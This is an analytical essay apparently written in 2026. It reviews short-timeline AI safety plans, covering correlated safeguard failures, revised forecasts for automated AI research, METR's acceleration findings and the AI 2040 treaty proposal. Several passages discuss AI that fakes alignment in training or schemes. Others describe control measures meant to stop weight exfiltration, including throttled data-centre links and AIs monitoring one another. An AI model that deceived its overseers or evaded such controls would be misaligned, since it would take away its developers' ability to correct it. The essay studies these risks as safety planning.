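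Hobbhahn could reply that few people work on AI safety, so a hundred years of their research is less than it sounds. A company with a million AI researchers could also try many ideas at once. But somebody has to divide up the work and put the results together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. Researchers have usually been scarcer, but that could change if their number suddenly grows a thousandfold.

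The 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up enough to keep pace with the dangers of more capable AI. Some researchers and forecasters have used this assumption to argue that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of six to twelve months.

Amdahl's law may overstate the problem because it treats the slow share of research as fixed. A company could reorganise its research to use fewer large training runs and more small experiments or theory. Its research on making AI more capable will have slow parts too, so safety would not necessarily fall behind. But theory, which might speed up the most because it needs the least compute, is also the work that Carlsmith thought people were worst at checking. The company would have to either wait for people to check it, losing much of the speed-up, or trust the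 AI.

Preparation helps because people can do some of the slow work beforehand, for instance by building tests and deciding how they will respond to the results. In the table, cutting the slow share from 20% to 10% raises the amount of research done in the three months from eleven months' worth to sixteen, about the same gain as making the AI infinitely fast. Carlsmith still thought extra time would be extremely valuable even to a company that had automated its alignment research, and he considered it extremely dangerous to do this research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

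### Whether the safeguards fail together

Since no single safeguard is reliable enough, all these plans use several. Suppose a company has three, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one cause, such as haste, is behind every failure, the safeguards always fail together, so all three fail 10% of the time and the second and third add nothing.

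Even a shared cause that explains a small share of failures can make the safeguards much more likely to fail together. If haste causes a tenth of each safeguard's failures and the rest are unrelated, all three fail together about 1.1% of the time, around eleven times the rate for independent safeguards. If haste causes half of the failures, the rate is about 5%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such shared causes in seven methods of making AI safe. They judged each method against seven ways to fail, including sudden jumps in capability, AIs that pretend early in training to be aligned, and developers who will not accept the cost of safety. They found that training from human feedback, training from AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. These three are also the cheapest of the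 seven methods and the easiest to add to the way companies already train models.

The methods with the fewest weaknesses would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. One of these, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expected it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted not to use it. A company in a race is therefore likely to choose several methods that hold it back less but fail in the same circumstances.

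Dung and Mai found one promising pair of techniques, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which might expose an AI that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and it is weak against early deception but less vulnerable to most of the other problems. Together they would cover everything on the list except the danger that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, and Dung and Mai called their whole analysis exploratory.

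They left out monitoring, control and safety tests, which make up most of the first layer of Hobbhahn's plan, so their findings do not transfer directly to it. They thought these methods differed enough from training to be promising additions. Hobbhahn's plan also keeps AI control in reserve, which gives it some protection against unreadable reasoning, one obvious shared cause of failure.

Several pieces of evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers written by AIs, each giving a reason to believe the next model is not scheming. The case would look strong if the papers were independent, but they may all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, ten papers are worth little more than one. The AIs that wrote them also share weights and training, so they may make the same mistakes, and the human reviewers may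 share biases.

Technically varied safeguards do little to protect a company from haste, because a company in a hurry may shorten its audits, read fewer of the monitors' reports and explain away the alarms. OpenBrain did something like this with its lie detectors in *AI 2027*. At least one safeguard should therefore be controlled by people who gain nothing from meeting the deadline, such as an outside tester with the power to delay a release. Bowman also wanted independent judges, but Hobbhahn's first layer does not include any.

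### Whether to plan for 2027 at all

Even a coherent plan for 2027 might not be the best use of anyone's time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good a person's work would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The paper calls this leverage, and leaves aside how likely each case is.

People who concentrate on 2027 usually argue that an early date is more dangerous and that fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out a lot, including that people working on AI safety could use more time to recruit others, raise money and understand the problem better. It notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of these people, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

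Forethought also considers how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented, because preventing one does more good if the future it saves is better. Two separate estimates put the value of that future 29% and 54% higher if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mostly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control of everything. The estimates for 2045 are lower than those for 2035, largely because China would have more influence by then.

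On the higher estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about one and a half points in the 2027 case. That assumes the two dates are equally likely. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, they would need to cut it by about three points.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may well meet this standard, and should probably concentrate on the early date. Donors should probably focus on a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours 2045. These recommendations depend on very uncertain numbers, and the researchers say they could easily have reached a different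 ranking if they had made their estimates on another day.

Hobbhahn argued more simply that a chance above about 10% calls for a plan. By that standard, the case for a plan was still strong in April 2026, when Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 25%, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026).

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Hobbhahn asked whether a plan for 2027 should exist and Forethought asked where more effort would do the most good. A small group can write a plan for 2027 while everyone else keeps preparing for AI that arrives later. Forethought itself lists detailed plans based on existing techniques among the things most valuable if AI comes early.

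However, the 10% threshold does not justify every measure such a plan might include. Racing for a lead, for example, could bring the dangerous period forward and use up the extra years that a later date would have allowed.

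## December 2025 to November 2026: the forecast date moves away and returns

The value of a plan for 2027 depends partly on how likely transformative AI is to arrive that year. In April 2025, most *AI 2027* authors considered 2027 or 2028 the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later.

The most likely year can fall well before the median because AI might take decades to arrive but cannot arrive in the past. As of August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland's forecast for an automated coder was a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% by October 2070.

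### The criticism of the timeline model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the calculations behind the date in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Kokotajlo and colleagues had extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can do. In one version of their model the length doubled at a steady rate, and in another each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before. titotal's main objection was that the second curve reaches infinity within a few years from almost any starting point.

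Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, an AI that starts with 15-minute tasks reaches month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) after 28 months. An AI that starts with 15-second tasks, which are sixty times shorter, gets there only eight months later. With steady doubling, the gap would be 27 months. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on METR's measurements. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's older data badly, and that a graph the team had shared did not show its model's actual output.

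The team admitted the error in the graph but defended the shape of the curve. An AI that can do any task a person can has no limit on task length, so the trend must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is coming. This is a good reason to expect a bend, but not to expect it at any particular time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from task length had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about the bend.

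### A later date, and a score of 65%

The team's *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 moved the dates later. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. They now thought AI was speeding up research much less than they had assumed in April.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in their story. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was far behind. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

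METR's measure of task length was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace the model implied. Anyone who used that graph to check progress would have thought AI was well behind schedule when it was on schedule.

The team estimated that AI's boost to software research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that date, far below the 65% average. An intelligence explosion depends far more on that boost than on OpenAI's revenue, so in February there was a decent case that the average understated how far off the scenario was.

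In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow down, so they moved the start to mid-2028 and the finish to mid-2030. By July, new data had raised the figure from 65% to about 75%, and in August they estimated it at 70% to 90%.

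### The dates come forward again

By April 2026 the median forecasts were already moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed this to coding agents improving faster than they had expected. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

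Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for how capable an automated coder has to be. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce that to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or around six months at his new rate. That part of the change in his forecast was a judgement about the threshold, which METR's data could not settle.

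| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The team described the August change as slight, although it brought Kokotajlo's median back into 2027. The method changed more than the dates. Besides task length, the team now used company revenue and "uplift", meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

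Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because it combined this approach with others in a fuller model.

Nobody knew the starting uplift very well. METR had found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because the people who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4. With the other guesses unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 puts the date in the spring of 2029, and 4 puts it in the autumn of 2027.

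### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November, outsiders trying to measure AI's effect on AI research had to rely on surveys and small studies. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

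METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR summarized this as progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

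Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued as before. The unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation.

### From twice as fast to 2027

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the *AI 2027* team's forecasts again. It took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which brings the total to about 1.7 times the old rate.

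The team had not expected a speed-up that large by November. In August, its probability was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress also requires much more than researchers who are 1.7 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked through the case in which AI doubles the overall rate.

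- If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms, so these have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
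- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep going at the new speed. Cotra's rough total was ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but staff may overestimate how much the models help them, and Cotra said the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which AI doesn't speed up overall progress as much until about April 2027. The multipliers in the story suggest a smaller lead. They exclude compute, so the multiplier of 3 in January 2027 means that AI as a whole improves only about twice as fast. On that conversion, the story passes an overall speedup of 1.7 by January, and the real lead is at most two months. By either estimate, the measure that was furthest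 behind in February had caught up.

The team then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Assume research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
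| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates could be too late. The last method includes this speed-up, and it gives later dates if its runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

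In the update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. They called for an urgent pause, or at least much slower development, because they did not think companies were on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

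### How far to trust the new date

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. They could not settle on an explanation for their August model being so wrong. Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's report, so agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

METR's range is wide enough to reverse the comparison with *AI 2027*. If progress had sped up only 1.3 times and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.24 times. *AI 2027* had roughly that speed-up in early 2026, so the world would be well behind the scenario instead of ahead of it. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the overall acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, and that much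 of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and outsiders have to take it largely on METR's word because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for that figure.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed the findings, later challenged the 80% figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he separated the compute used for training from the compute used to test researchers' ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips produce some of the extra progress. He calculated that AI's share then drops below 50%, which would put the AI-driven speed-up below about 1.45. This split matters for forecasts because a company can copy AI researchers much faster than it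 can build data centres.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a long wait for superintelligence think progress will slow after that, because other fields lack training data, and he argued that METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a similar distinction. He now expected full automation of AI research much sooner, but was only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thought that a doubling without a shortage of compute ruled out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still appear later.

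These objections weaken the forecast of superintelligence more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. The short-timeline plans depend mainly on the second forecast, because their hardest decisions come when AI takes over AI research.

### Forecasters outside the team

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

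The panel's milestone is much broader than a superhuman AI researcher. AI might take over the work of Anthropic's research staff years before it outperforms the best lawyers, teachers and managers, so a date of 2050 for the panel's milestone is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report. Even so, its dates are hard to reconcile with the probabilities of 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues gave to AI matching top experts in almost every field before 2028.

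Recent forecasting records support the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, always expecting progress to be slower than it was. AI experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been better to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Todd had underestimated progress too. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Forecasters' errors about benchmarks and revenue over 18 months are a reason to give less weight to their forecasts for the 2040s, though they don't prove those forecasts wrong.

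Hobbhahn's date of 2027 is still the right one for judging his plan, because the forecasters who had moved away from it have returned to it. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much, and Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks departs only slightly from that assumption.

The forecast still has a wide margin of error. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with moving the dates earlier but worried that some people were overreacting. He rejected any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

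## July 2026: the authors of AI 2027 propose a treaty

The *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, four months before their November forecast. It was their first full account of what governments should do. Everything else in the plan depends on a treaty between the United States and China, whereas in *AI 2027* the treaty talks between people fail, and Hobbhahn's plan assumes there will be no major treaty.

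The authors chose a treaty because they thought a few months' delay was far too short. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that companies would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess a model or retrain it with a different design. He doubted that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. "Most things take more than three months," he said. A company can't stop for years while its rivals continue, so the rivals have to stop too.

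Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say. His co-authors were Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that they wrote a story because they think most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good decisions in the story, but other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when it benefits them. The story therefore tests whether the deal could work if an American president wanted it, but not whether a president would want it.

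### The deal of 2029

In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody can control. They also expect to lose the race, so they prefer an enforced tie.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal starts with things that each can check:

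1. Data-centre owners and their suppliers declare their large purchases and sales of chips, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Analysts compare the lists, and each country sends inspectors to the other.
2. All new training stops. Companies can still run existing models for customers, while both countries fit devices in each other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new one.
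3. The two countries take joint control of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors follow the chips to their destination.
4. Nearly all chips, old and new, go into data centres that both countries can audit.

Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced, mostly because the chips were smuggled or discarded. Satellite images help find half of these chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Alexander's figure is slightly worse, with 1.5% of existing chips still missing.

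Better monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial cost would be less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. In the story, most other countries have joined the Consortium by the end of 2029. Each government still regulates its own companies, but the others can see what those companies are doing.

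### Open research and destructible data centres

MIRI's draft agreement of 2025 also relied on keeping track of chips, but it would have halted AI development for as long as necessary. In *AI 2040*, development starts again in 2030, at a slower pace and in public. Companies publish how they design and train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can look for dangerous methods, or for signs a company has secretly made its AI loyal to one person. Other companies and countries can catch up, and nobody gains much by racing to find a better algorithm that everyone will soon have. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes the plan as an arms control deal at the most basic level.

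Publishing algorithms reverses Aschenbrenner's advice, which began with keeping them secret. Publishing is less dangerous once inspectors watch nearly all the chips, because using someone else's method still requires hardware. But if the deal collapsed, everyone would still have the algorithms.

For that reason the Consortium tries to get most of its progress from more compute, which a government can switch off, and less from better algorithms. This creates a problem that Tom Davidson and others call "dry tinder". If the deal broke down after several years, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and a new race would go even faster than the one the deal had stopped.

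The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy or capture them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ended, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would wreck them first. The United States would likewise wreck its own data centres in Mongolia. Remote kill switches could have a similar effect. The aim is to return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal by destroying machines, not people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed this kind of deterrence without a treaty, but here the two governments would agree in advance on what they could destroy.

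### A cap, a pause and then superintelligence

From 2030 to 2035, the two countries raise a limit on AI's abilities at the same rate. They stop when AI matches the top human experts in every field.

The plan relies on AI control rather than assuming that this AI is trustworthy. The AI runs in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out its weights would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, AIs from rival companies and countries watch one another, and testers keep trying to break the defences. Companies also keep their models' reasoning readable, since they no longer gain much by making it unreadable. These measures are close to those in Hobbhahn's first layer, but the people using them have years to find out whether they work.

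Researchers first use the AIs to learn how to make AI more trustworthy. Once they have AIs that honestly try to help, they put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If this fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the story it succeeds by about 2040, and people give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander writes that this last step is quick only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

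He gives several reasons for not moving more slowly before then. Arms-control agreements tend to decay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country with hidden chips might build its own dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a model that now needs an enormous data centre.

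In the story, American output also rises about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to science fantasy, and the authors admit that their figures are uncertain. Slower growth would barely weaken the case for inspecting chips, but very fast growth would make the treaty harder to keep. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The governments in the story therefore negotiate over robots as well as AI. They agree to give the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20%, and everyone else 45%.

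### How likely the authors think it is

*AI 2040* also describes what America might do instead. Lifland estimated how each option would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029. The last column shows how likely five of the authors think each option is. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

| Plan | What America does | Time from automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of happening |
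|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

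Lifland had little confidence in the exact numbers, but he was confident that Plan A was much better than Plans B to D. He estimated that the chance of a takeover was 47 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely would therefore cut the overall chance of a takeover by nearly half a point. That is a good reason to argue for Plan A even though it will probably not happen. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that would probably not listen.

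Hobbhahn first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that the best available plan for a very hard problem would look like this.

### Plan S, the stricter alternative

Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a worldwide halt to building more capable AI. Like MIRI's draft agreement, it would track chips and ban research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, with about twice as much computing power for them because none would be needed for training. The halt would last at least a few years, and the authors would want any later progress to be much slower than under Plan A.

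They are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than their own Plan A, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. Lifland guessed that an international slowdown had a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or losing much of its force within five years. If that happened after three years, researchers under Plan A would already have used better AIs to make progress on alignment, while researchers under Plan S would have had only the old models.

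The best argument for Plan S is that it is simpler. Inspectors only have to verify that nobody is training a more capable model. Under Plan A, regulators in many countries have to keep deciding how much more capability is safe, and one bad decision could be fatal. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes trying Plan A might at least produce enough evidence of danger to persuade governments to switch to Plan S.

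The choice between the two plans depends on whether a deal is more likely to collapse than regulators are to make a fatal mistake. Lifland concedes that the plans would be close in value if the deal were very unlikely to collapse.

### Whether it is really a deal

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), argues that the authors worked out how two countries could destroy each other's compute but not how they would settle a dispute. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees. The critic points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way.

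The threat to destroy compute makes this gap more serious. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable tool can detect an AI becoming too dangerous, and experts may disagree about the evidence. A government might also destroy its rival's data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its own economy could manage better without them.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He said the plan was a large improvement on what exists now, even without formal procedures. That is probably true once countries have joined, but it is less convincing as a reason to join, because each country would have to put much of its economy at its rival's mercy before knowing how they would resolve disputes.

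The essay also objects to the surveillance in Plan A. Auditors would have physical access to the computers that run nearly all the world's AI, and the plan would ban new advanced models that people can run themselves. Only a small share of compute would come with a full guarantee that nobody keeps the user's data. Kokotajlo thought surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use.

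### Whether any government would agree

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that no terms would suit both the United States and China. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but those are the concessions the United States would least want to make. China would see a deal that kept the United States far ahead as containment.

China may also not think it is losing. The critic who asked whether Plan A was a deal put America's lead in AI models at about eight months, and noted that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. Kokotajlo accepted that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but said America would then have more, because the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal most.

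This reply explains only why one side would want to sign. The leader needs a reason too, and Kokotajlo gave one in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on the people who build them, whereas nuclear weapons pose little danger to the country that owns them. A president could also use superintelligence to become a dictator, which gives other American politicians a reason to want limits. The deal therefore requires both governments to fear their own AI, which will be difficult for politicians who do not yet accept that superintelligence is possible.

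Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan as written, but in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* he answers that political limits can move very suddenly. Like Aschenbrenner, he gives the response to Covid as an example. He advises anyone who is sure that neither government would sign to start work on an alternative.

### Whether a small project could escape

A country could sign the treaty and secretly run a project on chips that are unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. A reader objected that China might cheat anyway, since signing would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded. That is a plausible motive, but if China cheated with 1% of its chips, it would still have opened the other 99% to inspection, which is most of what America wanted from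 the deal.

A more serious threat is a discovery that lets a small group build superintelligence with little compute. Plan A restricts large clusters much more than it restricts ideas, and a hidden project would get most of the new methods from the plan's open research. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the team's model wrote that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading companies use seem to have been rare, and saw no clear reason why people would search harder for them under Plan A. The Consortium also wants the AIs it releases to the public to be bad at AI research.

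*Additional research for Plan A* says its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain. The argument for pausing for as long as five years in the 2030s depends heavily on their estimate of how long a secret project would take. If it took only three years, the treaty would have to end sooner or limit research much more strictly.

### Why the government would not take over the companies

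A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the story had missed the most obvious political response, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that if voters dislike the companies and candidates compete to offer the boldest policy, one candidate will promise a takeover, and that the US government already has legal powers to direct industry. The reader also argued that a government would see no need for a deal with China unless it believed in superintelligence, and that if it did, it would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands.

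Under Plan B in *AI 2040*, the government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the main American AI companies into a single project under the president, which is close to a takeover. Other countries cannot check what the project is doing, and by 2031 the president must choose between war with China and handing control to AI. Plan A tries to prevent this by spreading AI among dozens of companies and making their research public.

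This explains why the authors oppose a takeover, but not why a president would refuse the extra power. The reader's argument goes a little too far, though, because a government can control a dangerous industry without owning it. States negotiate treaties about weapons even though most weapons makers are private.

### The deal may come too late

In the story, without a deal, an automated coder would arrive in early 2030, a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. When the team began writing, Larsen's even-odds date was roughly 2030, and Kokotajlo already thought events would probably move faster.

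In November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the new forecast expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In the story, superintelligence comes less than a year after that milestone if nobody slows down. With the same interval, superintelligence would arrive by 2028, before that year's election and before the story's president proposes the treaty.

Governments could use parts of the deal sooner, but the team thinks that without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

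### Slowing American companies first

In August the team published a fallback that needs only one government. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests starting at home and inviting other countries to join later. The authors say the American government could begin almost immediately, and offer several options:

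- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. It would have to publish its safety research, so anyone who secretly used that share to improve a model would be giving the results to rivals.
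- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would have access to a model before it helped to build its successor.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a legal maximum.

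They suggest starting with the pause, then moving to either minimum shares or older models, and eventually to the limit on risk. Fixed shares of compute are easier to check, but most of the extra time they gain comes while AI is still fairly weak. A good risk limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. It would also reward them for using safer designs or withdrawing a model they had caught misbehaving. But it depends entirely on the assessors. Companies will lobby them, and a government could turn them against a company it dislikes.

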